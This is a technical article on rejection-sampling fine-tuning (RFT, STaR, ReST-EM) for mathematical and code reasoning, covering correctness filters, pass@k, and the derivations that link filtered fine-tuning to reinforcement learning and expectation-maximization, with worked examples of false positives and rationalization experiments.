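# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with correctness filters for mathematical and code reasoning

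## How the method works

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model on solutions written by a language model. The model attempts each problem many times. A program compares every attempt with a known answer or runs it against tests, and only the attempts that pass become training examples. Researchers use the method mostly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check results easily but few people can write good worked solutions. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already used a similar loop in *STaR*, and Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) called their variant ReST-EM in *Beyond Human Data*.

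### Problems that a program can check

Five public collections of problems recur throughout the research:

- GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each taking two to eight steps of arithmetic, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) published in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*.
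- APPS has 10,000 programming problems, from introductory exercises to competition level, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected for *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*.
- MBPP has 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each, from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*.
- HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*.

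These collections are now mostly too easy for frontier models. The clearest evidence comes from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, where *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) puts the top models between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, too close together to rank. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MATH-500 scores, though developers may leave out a benchmark for reasons other than its being too easy. The older scores are still useful for comparing two ways of training the same model.

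### Sampling, rationales and fine-tuning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\gamma)}$$

The model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The number $\gamma$ is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73 percent chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88 percent chance at 0.5. Near zero, the model picks the top token practically every time, so it writes the same solution on every run. This is called greedy decoding, and it makes sampling many times pointless. Chen and colleagues found that a model with 679 million parameters did best at a temperature of 0.2 with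 one attempt per problem, and at 0.8 with 100 attempts.

The probability that one sampled solution to a given problem passes the check is the pass rate, $p$. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples passes, which for independent samples equals $1-(1-p)^k$. With a pass rate of only 5 percent, 100 attempts will therefore yield at least one passing solution 99.4 percent of the time. In practice nobody knows $p$ exactly, and putting an estimate of it into this formula gives biased results. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n \geq k$ samples, count the number $c$ that pass, and compute

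$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ samples includes a passing one.

In mathematics, a sampled solution is a rationale (the written reasoning steps) followed by a final answer. In programming, it is a complete program. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of GSM8K problems when fine-tuned to write rationales, but 5.2 percent when fine-tuned to answer without them.

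Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen pairs of a problem $x$ and a solution $y$. It adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

which means raising the probability of each token $y_t$ of the solution, given the problem and the tokens before it. Nothing in this formula refers to whether a step is true. A false sentence in a training solution becomes more probable in the same way as a true one, so a great deal depends on what gets into the training set.

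### The loop

One full round of the method runs as follows.

1. Collect a set of problems, each with a reference answer or a set of tests.
2. Sample $k$ solutions to each problem.
3. Run a filter over the solutions and discard those that fail.
4. Remove duplicates, or cap the number of solutions per problem.
5. Fine-tune a model on the solutions that remain.
6. If another round seems worthwhile, return to step 2 with the new model as the sampler.

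The sampler must first be able to produce solutions in a usable format. Zelikman et al. and Singh et al. put a few worked examples in the prompt. Yuan et al. began by fine-tuning the model on GSM8K's human-written solutions, which they also kept in the final training set.

Step 4 matters because correct solutions are often repetitive, and easy problems produce many more of them than hard ones. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA-7B produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions from 100 samples per GSM8K problem, but only 5.25 of them had distinct lists of equations, even though the rule counts 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different. The rest repeated the same calculations in other words. Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 solutions per problem to prevent easy problems from dominating the training data. Without the cap, 32 samples would yield about 29 correct solutions for a problem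 with a 90 percent pass rate, but only one or two for a problem with a 5 percent pass rate.

A problem that the model never solves adds no examples to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues tried to get examples from such problems with a method they called rationalization. They gave the model the correct answer as a hint, then trained it on the resulting rationale with the hint removed.

| | STaR | RFT (Yuan et al. version) | ReST-EM |
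|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per problem and round | 1, greedy | 100, temperature 0.7 | 32 (MATH) or 64 (APPS), temperature 0.7 |
| First sampler | Pre-trained model with worked examples in the prompt | Model fine-tuned on human solutions | Pre-trained model with worked examples in the prompt |
| Limit on correct solutions | None needed | One per distinct list of equations | 10 per problem |
| Rounds | Until accuracy levels off | 1 | Several |

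From the second round on, researchers can either continue fine-tuning the model from the previous round or go back to the original pre-trained model and fine-tune it on the new solutions. If they go back, earlier rounds influence the result only through the data. Zelikman and colleagues go back to the original model each time to avoid overfitting, which means that the model fits its training problems too closely and does worse on others. Singh and colleagues do the same, and they compared the two options on a version of Google's PaLM 2 model that they trained on APPS. The options gave similar results on new APPS problems, but retraining the original model did substantially better on HumanEval, which was not used in the training. This is one comparison on one model, but it supports going back to the original model when the model has to remain useful beyond its training problems.

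### Answer checkers and unit tests

A correctness filter keeps a solution only if its final answer matches the reference or its program passes the tests. For mathematics, the checker first extracts the answer from the text, which in MATH solutions is inside the braces of a LaTeX command, `\boxed{}`. It then normalises the answer, so that equivalent forms are written the same way, and compares it with the reference. The rules that Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for MATH ignore spaces, make units optional, treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number and accept the factors of a polynomial in any order.

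No set of rules covers every equivalent form of an answer. When the checker fails to recognize one, it rejects a correct solution, which is a false negative. This is rarely a problem for the whole-number answers of GSM8K, but MATH answers can be complicated formulas, and *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports that different extraction rules changed measured accuracy on MATH by up to 5 percent. In RFT, false negatives remove good examples from the training data. The checker can also add bad examples by accepting solutions with wrong reasoning or incorrect programs, which are false positives. Yuan and colleagues prevent some false positives by recomputing each calculation in Python and discarding solutions with arithmetic errors.

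Programs need a different kind of check, because many programs can do the same job and comparing their text with a reference program would reject most correct ones. A unit test instead runs the program on a given input and compares the output with the expected one. In one MBPP task, the function must check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. The number 73 qualifies, since twice 37 is 74. The task's three tests require the output "False" for 70, "False" for 23 and "True" for 73, and the filter keeps a program only if it passes all three.

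A one-line program that always returns "False" would pass two of these tests, so the filter would have kept it if the task had included only those two. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar problem in real data when they inspected 12 APPS problems that a model had passed with only two tests each. Eight of the solutions were false positives. Running unknown code is also a security risk, so Chen and colleagues ran generated programs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the host machine and the network.

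### A worked example

Suppose a model writes four solutions to this invented problem: "Maya buys 3 packs of 8 stickers and gives away 6 stickers. How many does she have left?" The reference answer is 18.

| Sample | Rationale | Answer | Reasoning | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 8 = 24 stickers. 24 − 6 = 18. | 18 | Right | Keeps |
| B | The 6 stickers come out of one pack, which leaves 8 − 6 = 2. The other packs hold 2 × 8 = 16. 16 + 2 = 18. | 18 | Right | Keeps |
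| C | 3 × 8 = 24 stickers. 24 + 6 = 30. | 30 | Wrong | Discards |
| D | Each pack holds 6 stickers. 3 × 6 = 18, so she has 18 left. | 18 | Wrong | Keeps |

Sample D contains two errors that cancel. The wrong pack size makes the total 6 too low, and the missing subtraction makes the result 6 too high. Recomputing the arithmetic would not catch this, because 3 × 6 is 18. Removing duplicates would not remove D either, because no other sample has the same list of equations. If the model had written fifty copies of A, deduplication would have reduced them to one training example and kept D.

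The training set therefore gains three examples, each pairing the problem with rationale A, B or D and the answer 18. Fine-tuning raises the probability of all three texts, including the sentence that each pack holds 6 stickers. The trace error rate, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step, is one in three here. The filter still raises the share of sound solutions from two in four to two in three. Zelikman and colleagues assume that rationales that lead to correct answers are better than those that lead to wrong ones.

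### Learned reward models

The alternative to a correctness filter is a learned reward model, which is trained to score solutions. Cobbe and colleagues built one, which they called a verifier, for GSM8K. They fine-tuned a generator on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions per problem and labelled each by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a separate model to predict the label from the problem and the solution. A model trained this way is an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM). A process-supervised reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps, so it could in principle give a low score to the sticker solution with the wrong pack size.

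That work used the verifier to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions at test time. Such a model could also filter training data by keeping the highest-scoring solutions or all those above a threshold. An ORM needs reference answers during training, but it can then score solutions to problems that have none. Its training labels still contain false positives, since solutions like D count as correct. ORM training also uses the failed solutions, which ordinary RFT discards. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) combines the two methods by fine-tuning a generator on the correct solutions and training a verifier on both correct and incorrect ones.

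### Self-generated data and distillation

In the basic loop, a model is fine-tuned on its own solutions, while in distillation it is fine-tuned on solutions from another, usually stronger, model. The filter may be the same, but the reasons for any improvement differ, because a distilled model can learn methods that it would rarely or never have sampled itself. Singh and colleagues tried both on MATH with PaLM 2-S, which gained more from the filtered solutions of the larger PaLM 2-L than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the training problems. Some experiments mix the two sources. For example, Yuan and colleagues pooled correct solutions from several LLaMA models and fine-tuned models of different sizes on the pool.

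### Expert iteration and reinforcement learning

The loop derives from expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) presented in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* for sequential decisions such as moves in a game. A tree search plans better moves, a neural network trains to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. RFT replaces the tree search with repeated sampling and a filter.

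RFT is also closely related to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher reward, in this case 1 for a solution that passes and 0 for one that fails. Standard reinforcement learning keeps updating the model and drawing new samples from the latest version, whereas RFT draws a whole batch from a fixed model before fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues present this as an alternative to continual sampling, which takes a lot of compute for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Developers also use RFT before reinforcement learning to give the later training a better starting model.

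## The mathematics of training on filtered samples

The fine-tuning loss depends only on the solutions in the training set, but the goal is a model that solves more problems. The loss can be connected to this goal by deriving the method either as a form of reinforcement learning or as expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating unobserved variables and refitting a model to the estimates.

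In both, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes the whole solution $y$ to problem $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the solution passes the filter and 0 if it fails. All logarithms are natural.

### Expected correctness and its gradient

The pass rate on a problem is the total probability of all solutions that pass:

$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

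Adding this up over the training problems gives $J(\theta) = \sum_i p_\theta(x_i)$, the number of problems that the model can expect to solve with one attempt each. To increase $J$, training should move the parameters along its gradient. Nobody can compute the sum over all possible solutions, but since $\nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, the gradient becomes an average over samples from the model:

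$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\left[\, r(x_i,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_i)\,\right]$$

This is the policy gradient of reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues use it to explain STaR. The 0/1 reward acts as the filter by removing the term of every sample that fails. In the sticker problem, the term for solution C disappears, leaving the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on A, B and D. The first fine-tuning step on filtered samples is therefore an ordinary reinforcement-learning step.

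No term in this gradient directly lowers the probability of C. The probabilities of all possible solutions add up to 1, so any probability that A, B and D gain must come from other solutions, but not necessarily from C.

The training gradient exactly matches the policy gradient only at the first step, because after that the model has changed but the samples still come from the old one. Zelikman and colleagues accept this approximation when they take several gradient steps on the same batch. They also replace random sampling with greedy decoding, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy but can bias which rationales the model explores. Since unsolved problems add nothing to the estimate, the loop stops improving once the model solves no new training problems.

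### Why later steps still help

A short inequality explains why training can continue on old samples. The new model's pass rate is an average over solutions from the old model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, if each solution counts in proportion to how much more probable it has become:

$$p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

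Any positive number $u$ satisfies $u \geq 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$p_\theta(x) \;\geq\; p_{\text{old}}(x) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\, r(x,y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Only the average of $r \log \pi_\theta$ on the right-hand side changes during training, and this average is the fine-tuning objective on the solutions that pass the filter. Fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) contains a more general version of this derivation. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) conclude from the same connection that fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective when the reward is sparse, as it is with a pass/fail check.

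The floor is tight only when the new model equals the old one, as *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) points out for a related bound. Suppose the old model passes a problem 10 percent of the time. If training doubles the probability of every passing solution, the true pass rate is 20 percent and the floor is 16.9 percent. If training makes them ten times as probable, the model always passes, but the floor is only 33 percent. The old samples become a poorer guide to the model's current performance as it moves further from the old one, which is a reason to draw new samples.

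Qin and Springenberg try to tighten the bound instead. Their variant gives more weight to solutions that the current model finds more probable than a reference model does, and they report 66.7 percent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found only a small gain. Using rewards from rejection sampling, the variant averaged 31.86 across five mathematics benchmarks, against 30.28 for ordinary fine-tuning. On this evidence, the looseness of the bound seems to reduce performance only slightly in practice.

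Discarding failed samples also stabilises training. Log-probability has no lower limit, so an objective that pushes it down for failed samples can be improved without end, and training on old failures can ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing them leaves an objective with an upper limit. However, the model then stays closer to the one that produced the samples, so it can make less progress before the next round of sampling.

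### The expectation-maximization account

Singh and colleagues reach the same training loop by another route. They treat success as an event and maximise its log-probability, which for a 0/1 reward is $\log p_\theta(x)$, the log pass rate. Let $q$ be any distribution over solutions that pass. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y)}\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

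when $q$ covers every passing solution that the model can write. The inequality also holds if $q$ misses some of them. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/\pi_\theta)$ over samples from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate.

The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

1. **E-step.** Keep the model fixed and choose the $q$ that makes the bound as high as possible. The best choice is $q(y) = r(x,y)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, which is the model's own distribution conditioned on success. Failing solutions get probability zero, and passing solutions keep their proportions to one another.
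2. **M-step.** Keep $q$ fixed and choose the parameters that make the bound as high as possible. This means maximising the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over solutions from $q$, which is supervised fine-tuning on the solutions that passed.

After the E-step, the bound equals the log pass rate. The M-step cannot lower the bound, and the new log pass rate is at least as high as the bound, so a full round cannot lower the log pass rate. This guarantee requires an exact E-step and applies only to the training problems. Real runs replace $q$ with a few dozen samples. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, training performance kept rising over the rounds while test performance did not.

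The E-step also explains the method's name. In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from a convenient distribution and accepting each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow a target distribution. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) applies this to reasoning models. If the target is the model's distribution over rationales given the correct answer, each rationale should be accepted with the probability that the model gives that answer after it. This probability is usually close to 0 or 1 because a finished rationale nearly determines the answer, so keeping only samples with correct answers gives nearly the same result. According to the same paper, the usual practice of drawing a fixed number of samples for every problem is flawed because hard problems need many more draws before one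 passes.

Online reinforcement learning averages over samples from the current model $\pi_\theta$, while the M-step averages over samples from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the whole round.

Singh and colleagues fit several related methods into this scheme. Yuan and colleagues' version of RFT is one E-step followed by one M-step, and STaR uses greedy decoding in its E-step. Reward-weighted regression, an older method from robotics, weights each sample by $\exp(r)$. With a 0/1 reward, failed solutions would get a weight of 1 and passing ones about 2.7, so failures would stay in the training set. The loop filters out failures only when the weight is the reward itself, which gives them a weight of 0.

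### How sample counts weight the problems

A problem with pass rate $p$ yields $kp$ passing solutions from $k$ samples on average, so easy problems influence the training more than hard ones. With $k = 32$, problems with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 yield an average of 28.8 and 3.2 passing solutions, respectively.

| Rule | Solutions or weight at $p = 0.9$ | Solutions or weight at $p = 0.1$ | Ratio |
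|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every passing solution | 28.8 | 3.2 | 9 to 1 |
| Keep at most 10 per problem | 10 | 3.2 | about 3 to 1 |
| Give each solved problem a total weight of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

These rules correspond to different objectives. The policy gradient for one problem is $\nabla p = p \cdot \mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta \mid \text{pass}]$, the pass rate times the average gradient over passing solutions. If the training set keeps every passing solution, the problem contributes about $kp$ such gradients, which add up to $k\nabla p$, so the first training step follows the gradient of the summed pass rate. If each problem has a total weight of 1, it contributes the average gradient itself, $\nabla p / p = \nabla \log p$, so the first step follows the gradient of the summed log pass rate.

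Doubling the pass rate on a problem raises the sum of logarithms by the same amount whether the rate goes from 10 to 20 percent or from 45 to 90 percent. The plain sum rises four and a half times as much in the second case, where the problem is easier.

Capping the number of correct samples kept per problem gives a weighting between equal weight and weight proportional to pass rate. With 32 samples and a cap of 10, problems with pass rates above roughly 31 percent (10 in 32) have the same weight, while those below it are weighted in proportion to their pass rates. With the 64 samples that Singh and colleagues draw for APPS, the threshold drops to about 16 percent. The exact E-step divides by the pass rate, which gives every problem the same total weight. The training objective that Singh and colleagues derive from it omits this division, and their cap partly restores its effect.

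Equal weighting only approximates the log objective, because problems without a passing sample drop out. *ANCORA* (2026) shows that dividing by the number of successes yields exactly the gradient of $\log p$ multiplied by $1-(1-p)^k$, the chance of at least one success. With 32 samples, this factor is 97 percent for a problem with a pass rate of 0.1. For a pass rate of 0.001 it is 3 percent, and the contribution shrinks to about $k \nabla p$, the same as if the training set kept every solution. Equal weighting therefore helps problems that the model solves occasionally much more than problems that it almost never solves. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes a version that avoids this problem by sampling until a correct solution appears and then training on it. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the log pass rate, but requires an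 average of 1,000 attempts when the pass rate is 0.001.

The logarithm is not obviously the better goal. One argument for it is that the gradient of $\log p$ equals the sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, weighted by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so it also rewards a model for solving a problem once in many attempts. *ANCORA* contrasts this with the plain pass rate, which improves results for small $k$ without necessarily extending the range of problems that the model can solve. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* is more sceptical. In ordinary supervised learning the logarithm comes from maximum likelihood, but that interpretation does not carry over naturally when many different solutions count as correct, and the paper expresses doubt that a rigorous justification exists.

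### The cost of learning from rare successes

Even with a perfect filter, one obstacle on hard problems is sampling a correct solution. At a pass rate of 1 percent, 32 samples have only a 28 percent chance of including at least one correct solution, and raising that chance to 95 percent would take 299 samples.

Once there is a passing solution, the model has to move further to imitate it. Suppose that fine-tuning succeeds completely, so that the new model's distribution on a problem is the old one conditioned on success. Every passing solution is then $1/p$ times as probable as before, and the divergence from the old model is

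$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)/p}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \log \frac{1}{p}$$

For a problem with pass rate p, the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the old model is −ln p, which is about 0.1 for a pass rate of 0.9, 2.3 for 0.1 and 4.6 for 0.01. Of all distributions that always pass on the problem, the filtered one is the closest to the old model by this measure. It also preserves the relative probabilities of passing solutions, so a solution that was half as probable as another before training is still half as probable afterwards.

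Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, extend this calculation to a model that reaches some target accuracy $\eta$ below 100 percent. Their setting is iterative direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a passing and a failing solution instead of on passing solutions alone, but the result does not depend on the training method. Their Proposition 3.2 assumes a perfect checker and a problem with one success in $k$ samples, so that the estimated pass rate is $1/k$. It states that

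$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) \;\gtrsim\; \eta \log k - H(\eta) + \Omega(1/k),$$

where $H(\eta) = -\eta\log\eta-(1-\eta)\log(1-\eta)$ and the last term becomes negligible for large $k$. The proof sorts all solutions into passing and failing and uses the fact that merging outcomes can never increase a divergence. For a target of 90 percent, the bound is about 0.4 with one success in 2 samples and 2.2 with one success in 16. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives $\log k$, which is the $\log(1/p)$ above with $p = 1/k$.

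The minimum divergence is the same for any method that brings the same problem to the same accuracy, whether the training solutions come from repeated sampling, a human or a corrected attempt. The bound therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Rao and colleagues' argument against drawing many samples. The effect of a large $k$ is to let harder problems into the training set. Rao and colleagues also measured the divergence of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 after training, and it rose from 0.0031 with 2 samples per problem to 0.0071 with 16. However, the number of training pairs also rose, from about 5,200 to 16,200, which could account for some of the difference.

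### The share of false positives

All these derivations concern the pass rate, and the pass rate includes false positives. Let $a$ be the chance that a sampled solution is sound and $e$ the chance that an unsound one passes anyway. If every sound solution passes, the pass rate is $a + (1-a)e$, and the share of accepted solutions that are unsound is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,e}{a + (1-a)\,e}$$

With $e = 0.05$ and $a = 0.8$, 1,000 samples contain on average 800 sound solutions, which all pass, and 200 unsound ones, of which 10 pass. The false-positive share is 10 in 810, or about 1 percent. With the same filter and $a = 0.05$, an average of 50 sound and 47.5 unsound solutions pass, and the share is about 49 percent. The share is higher because the harder problem produces many more unsound solutions and far fewer sound ones.

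The following table applies the formula to 32 samples from each of five problems, again with $e = 0.05$.

| Chance of a sound solution | Sound solutions accepted | Unsound solutions accepted | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25.6 | 0.3 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 16.0 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.20 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 49% |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 83% |

Rules that keep solutions to easy problems from vastly outnumbering solutions to hard ones also make the training data less reliable, unless the filter keeps $e$ very low. If the training set includes every accepted solution from these five problems, about 10 percent of it is unsound. A cap of 10 solutions per problem raises that to about 15 percent, because it removes solutions only from the easy problems, where nearly all are sound. If each problem contributes one accepted solution, about 31 percent of the set is unsound.

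False negatives increase the false-positive share. If the checker also rejects a tenth of the sound solutions, the share at $a = 0.05$ rises from 49 to 51 percent.

In practice nobody knows $a$, but the number of attempts before a success gives some indication of it. This is the subject of Rao and colleagues' Proposition 3.1. They consider a problem with exactly one accepted solution in $k$ attempts and make three assumptions, which they set out in the paper's appendix:

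- $e$ is the same for every problem.
- The checker accepts every sound solution.
- Before the attempts, every value of $a$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior).

Under these assumptions, the expected false-positive share always rises with $k$. If two problems have one success each, the one with more failures is more likely to have a low $a$, and the false-positive share is higher when $a$ is lower. Integrating over $a$ gives an expected share of $ke/(1+ke)$. With $e = 0.05$, this is 9 percent for one success in 2 attempts, 44 percent for one in 16 and 83 percent for one in 100.

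The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the numbers. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that $e$ varies between problems, for example because a random guess is more likely to be right on a multiple-choice question. A uniform prior also poorly describes a training set on which the model already does well. Still, their human reviewers found more false positives among problems that had needed more attempts. The argument applies to RFT as well as DPO, since RFT would accept the same lone success.

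### Whether repeated rounds remove wrong steps

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves that false positives can disappear in later rounds under certain conditions, even if filtering leaves the proportions among passing solutions unchanged. The analysis covers STaR without rationalization and treats a solution as a fixed number of steps, each with the same number of possible results. It assumes that the model sees only the previous step's result when it writes the next one (the Markov property), and that after each round the model exactly reproduces the step frequencies in the accepted solutions.

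A simple case has two problems, two steps and two possible results per step. A solution can reach the right answer by taking both steps correctly or by making two errors that cancel. Suppose each step is right with probability 0.75. Both steps are right in 56.25 percent of samples and both are wrong in 6.25 percent, so 10 percent of accepted solutions contain wrong steps. After fitting to the accepted solutions, the model takes each step correctly with probability 0.9. The share of accepted solutions with wrong steps falls to 1.2 percent in the next round and 0.015 percent in the one after. The odds of a wrong step start at 1 to 3 and are squared in every round.

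In the general theorem, which covers any number of steps and results, accuracy rises towards 100 percent if the starting model does better than chance at every step, or at every step but one. If it is at chance on two or more steps, the loop makes no progress. With two steps at chance, correct solutions and solutions with cancelling errors are equally common among those accepted, and the filter cannot separate them.

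Chang and colleagues tested the theory on small tasks, such as converting numbers below eight to binary, with GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini. They trained the models from scratch to make errors at chosen rates and gave them only the previous step as input. Accuracy roughly followed the predicted curves but rose faster, because the models gave extra probability to steps that were already common in the data. When two steps were at chance, accuracy did not approach its maximum, as the theorem predicts, although the other steps still improved.

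This proof depends mainly on the Markov property. Wrong steps disappear because both problems share the same intermediate results. After a first error on one problem, the model reaches an intermediate result that correct reasoning produces on the other, and most accepted solutions that pass through it continue with the steps that are correct for the other problem. The second, cancelling error therefore becomes rare. A real language model reads the whole problem and all earlier steps, so it can learn to make both errors together. If such a model fitted the accepted solutions in the example exactly, it would pass every time after one round, but 10 percent of its solutions would still contain wrong steps in every later round.

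## Self-taught reasoning and rationalization

In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman and colleagues use rationalization to get training examples from problems that the model fails. They show the model the correct answer and have it write a rationale. This adds problems that would otherwise be missing from the training data, but a model given the answer can also write steps that do not lead to it.

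### The STaR algorithm

STaR needs a pre-trained model, a large set of problems with reference answers, and a few examples with rationales, typically about ten.

1. Put the worked examples in front of each problem and have the model write one rationale and answer by greedy decoding.
2. Keep the solutions whose final answer matches the reference.
3. For each problem that the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write a new rationale.
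4. Keep the new solutions that end with the correct answer, and delete the hint from the problem text.
5. Fine-tune the original pre-trained model on both groups of solutions.
6. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model as the sampler, until accuracy levels off.

In multiple-choice questions, the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the right option. In one worked example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The rationale is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout, and that a cart makes the most sense for holding them. For addition problems, the hint is the sum, which appears before the calculation.

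The filter in step 4 is weaker than the one in step 2. Both compare the final answer with the reference, but in step 4 the model can copy that answer from the prompt.

### Why the loop stalls without hints

Without hints, the loop stalls once the model solves no new problems in a round. Under greedy decoding, a problem the model failed remains unsolved until training on other problems changes the model enough that it can solve it.

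When learning addition without hints, for example, the model generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. With hints, it received examples of every length from the start and learned several lengths at once.

An alternative to hints is to sample many solutions per problem. Zelikman and colleagues tried this at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and consistently got worse models than with STaR without rationalization. More of the correct answers came from wrong reasoning, and the written calculations gradually became meaningless. Drawing ten samples also took about ten times as long as drawing one. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless sampled at 0.7 for their version of RFT.

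### What the hint does to the objective

Zelikman and colleagues suggest that rationalization could count as an off-policy estimate of the pass-rate gradient, which means that the samples come from a different distribution than the model's own. Let $h$ be the hint. If the hinted model can write every passing solution that the unhinted model can, then

$$\nabla p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,h)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,h)}\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

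The fraction corrects for the hint. If the model writes a rationale one time in ten with the hint but one time in a million without it, the rationale's correct weight is 0.00001. STaR leaves the fraction out and gives the rationale a weight of 1, the same as a solution the model found without a hint.

Putting the fraction back would not fix the method, because rationales for problems the model cannot solve would then contribute almost nothing and the loop would stall as before. Rationalization works only by departing from the gradient, so the derivations that justify training on filtered samples do not cover it, and it has to be justified by experiments.

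### Experiments with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues first tested STaR on adding two numbers of one to five digits. They used GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by current standards. Each rationale was a scratchpad that added the digits from right to left, one pair per line, and recorded the carry. With only worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got less than 1 percent of two-digit sums right. One round of training raised this to 32 percent. After 16 rounds, accuracy over all lengths was 89.5 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained to give sums without a rationale.

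The comparison is not quite even, because STaR could learn from more distinct sums. The direct model trained on 10,000 examples, while STaR drew 10,000 problems from a pool of 50,000 in every round. In a further run, Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums from the 20th round on. The model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained on, although training became less stable.

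The other two tasks were GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of 12,247 questions about everyday knowledge with five options each.

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Accuracy after STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| Accuracy after STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |
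| Share of training problems in the final set, without rationalization | 69.7% | 25.0% |
| The same share with rationalization | 86.7% | 28.7% |
| Part of that share that came from hints | 8.5% | 0.5% |

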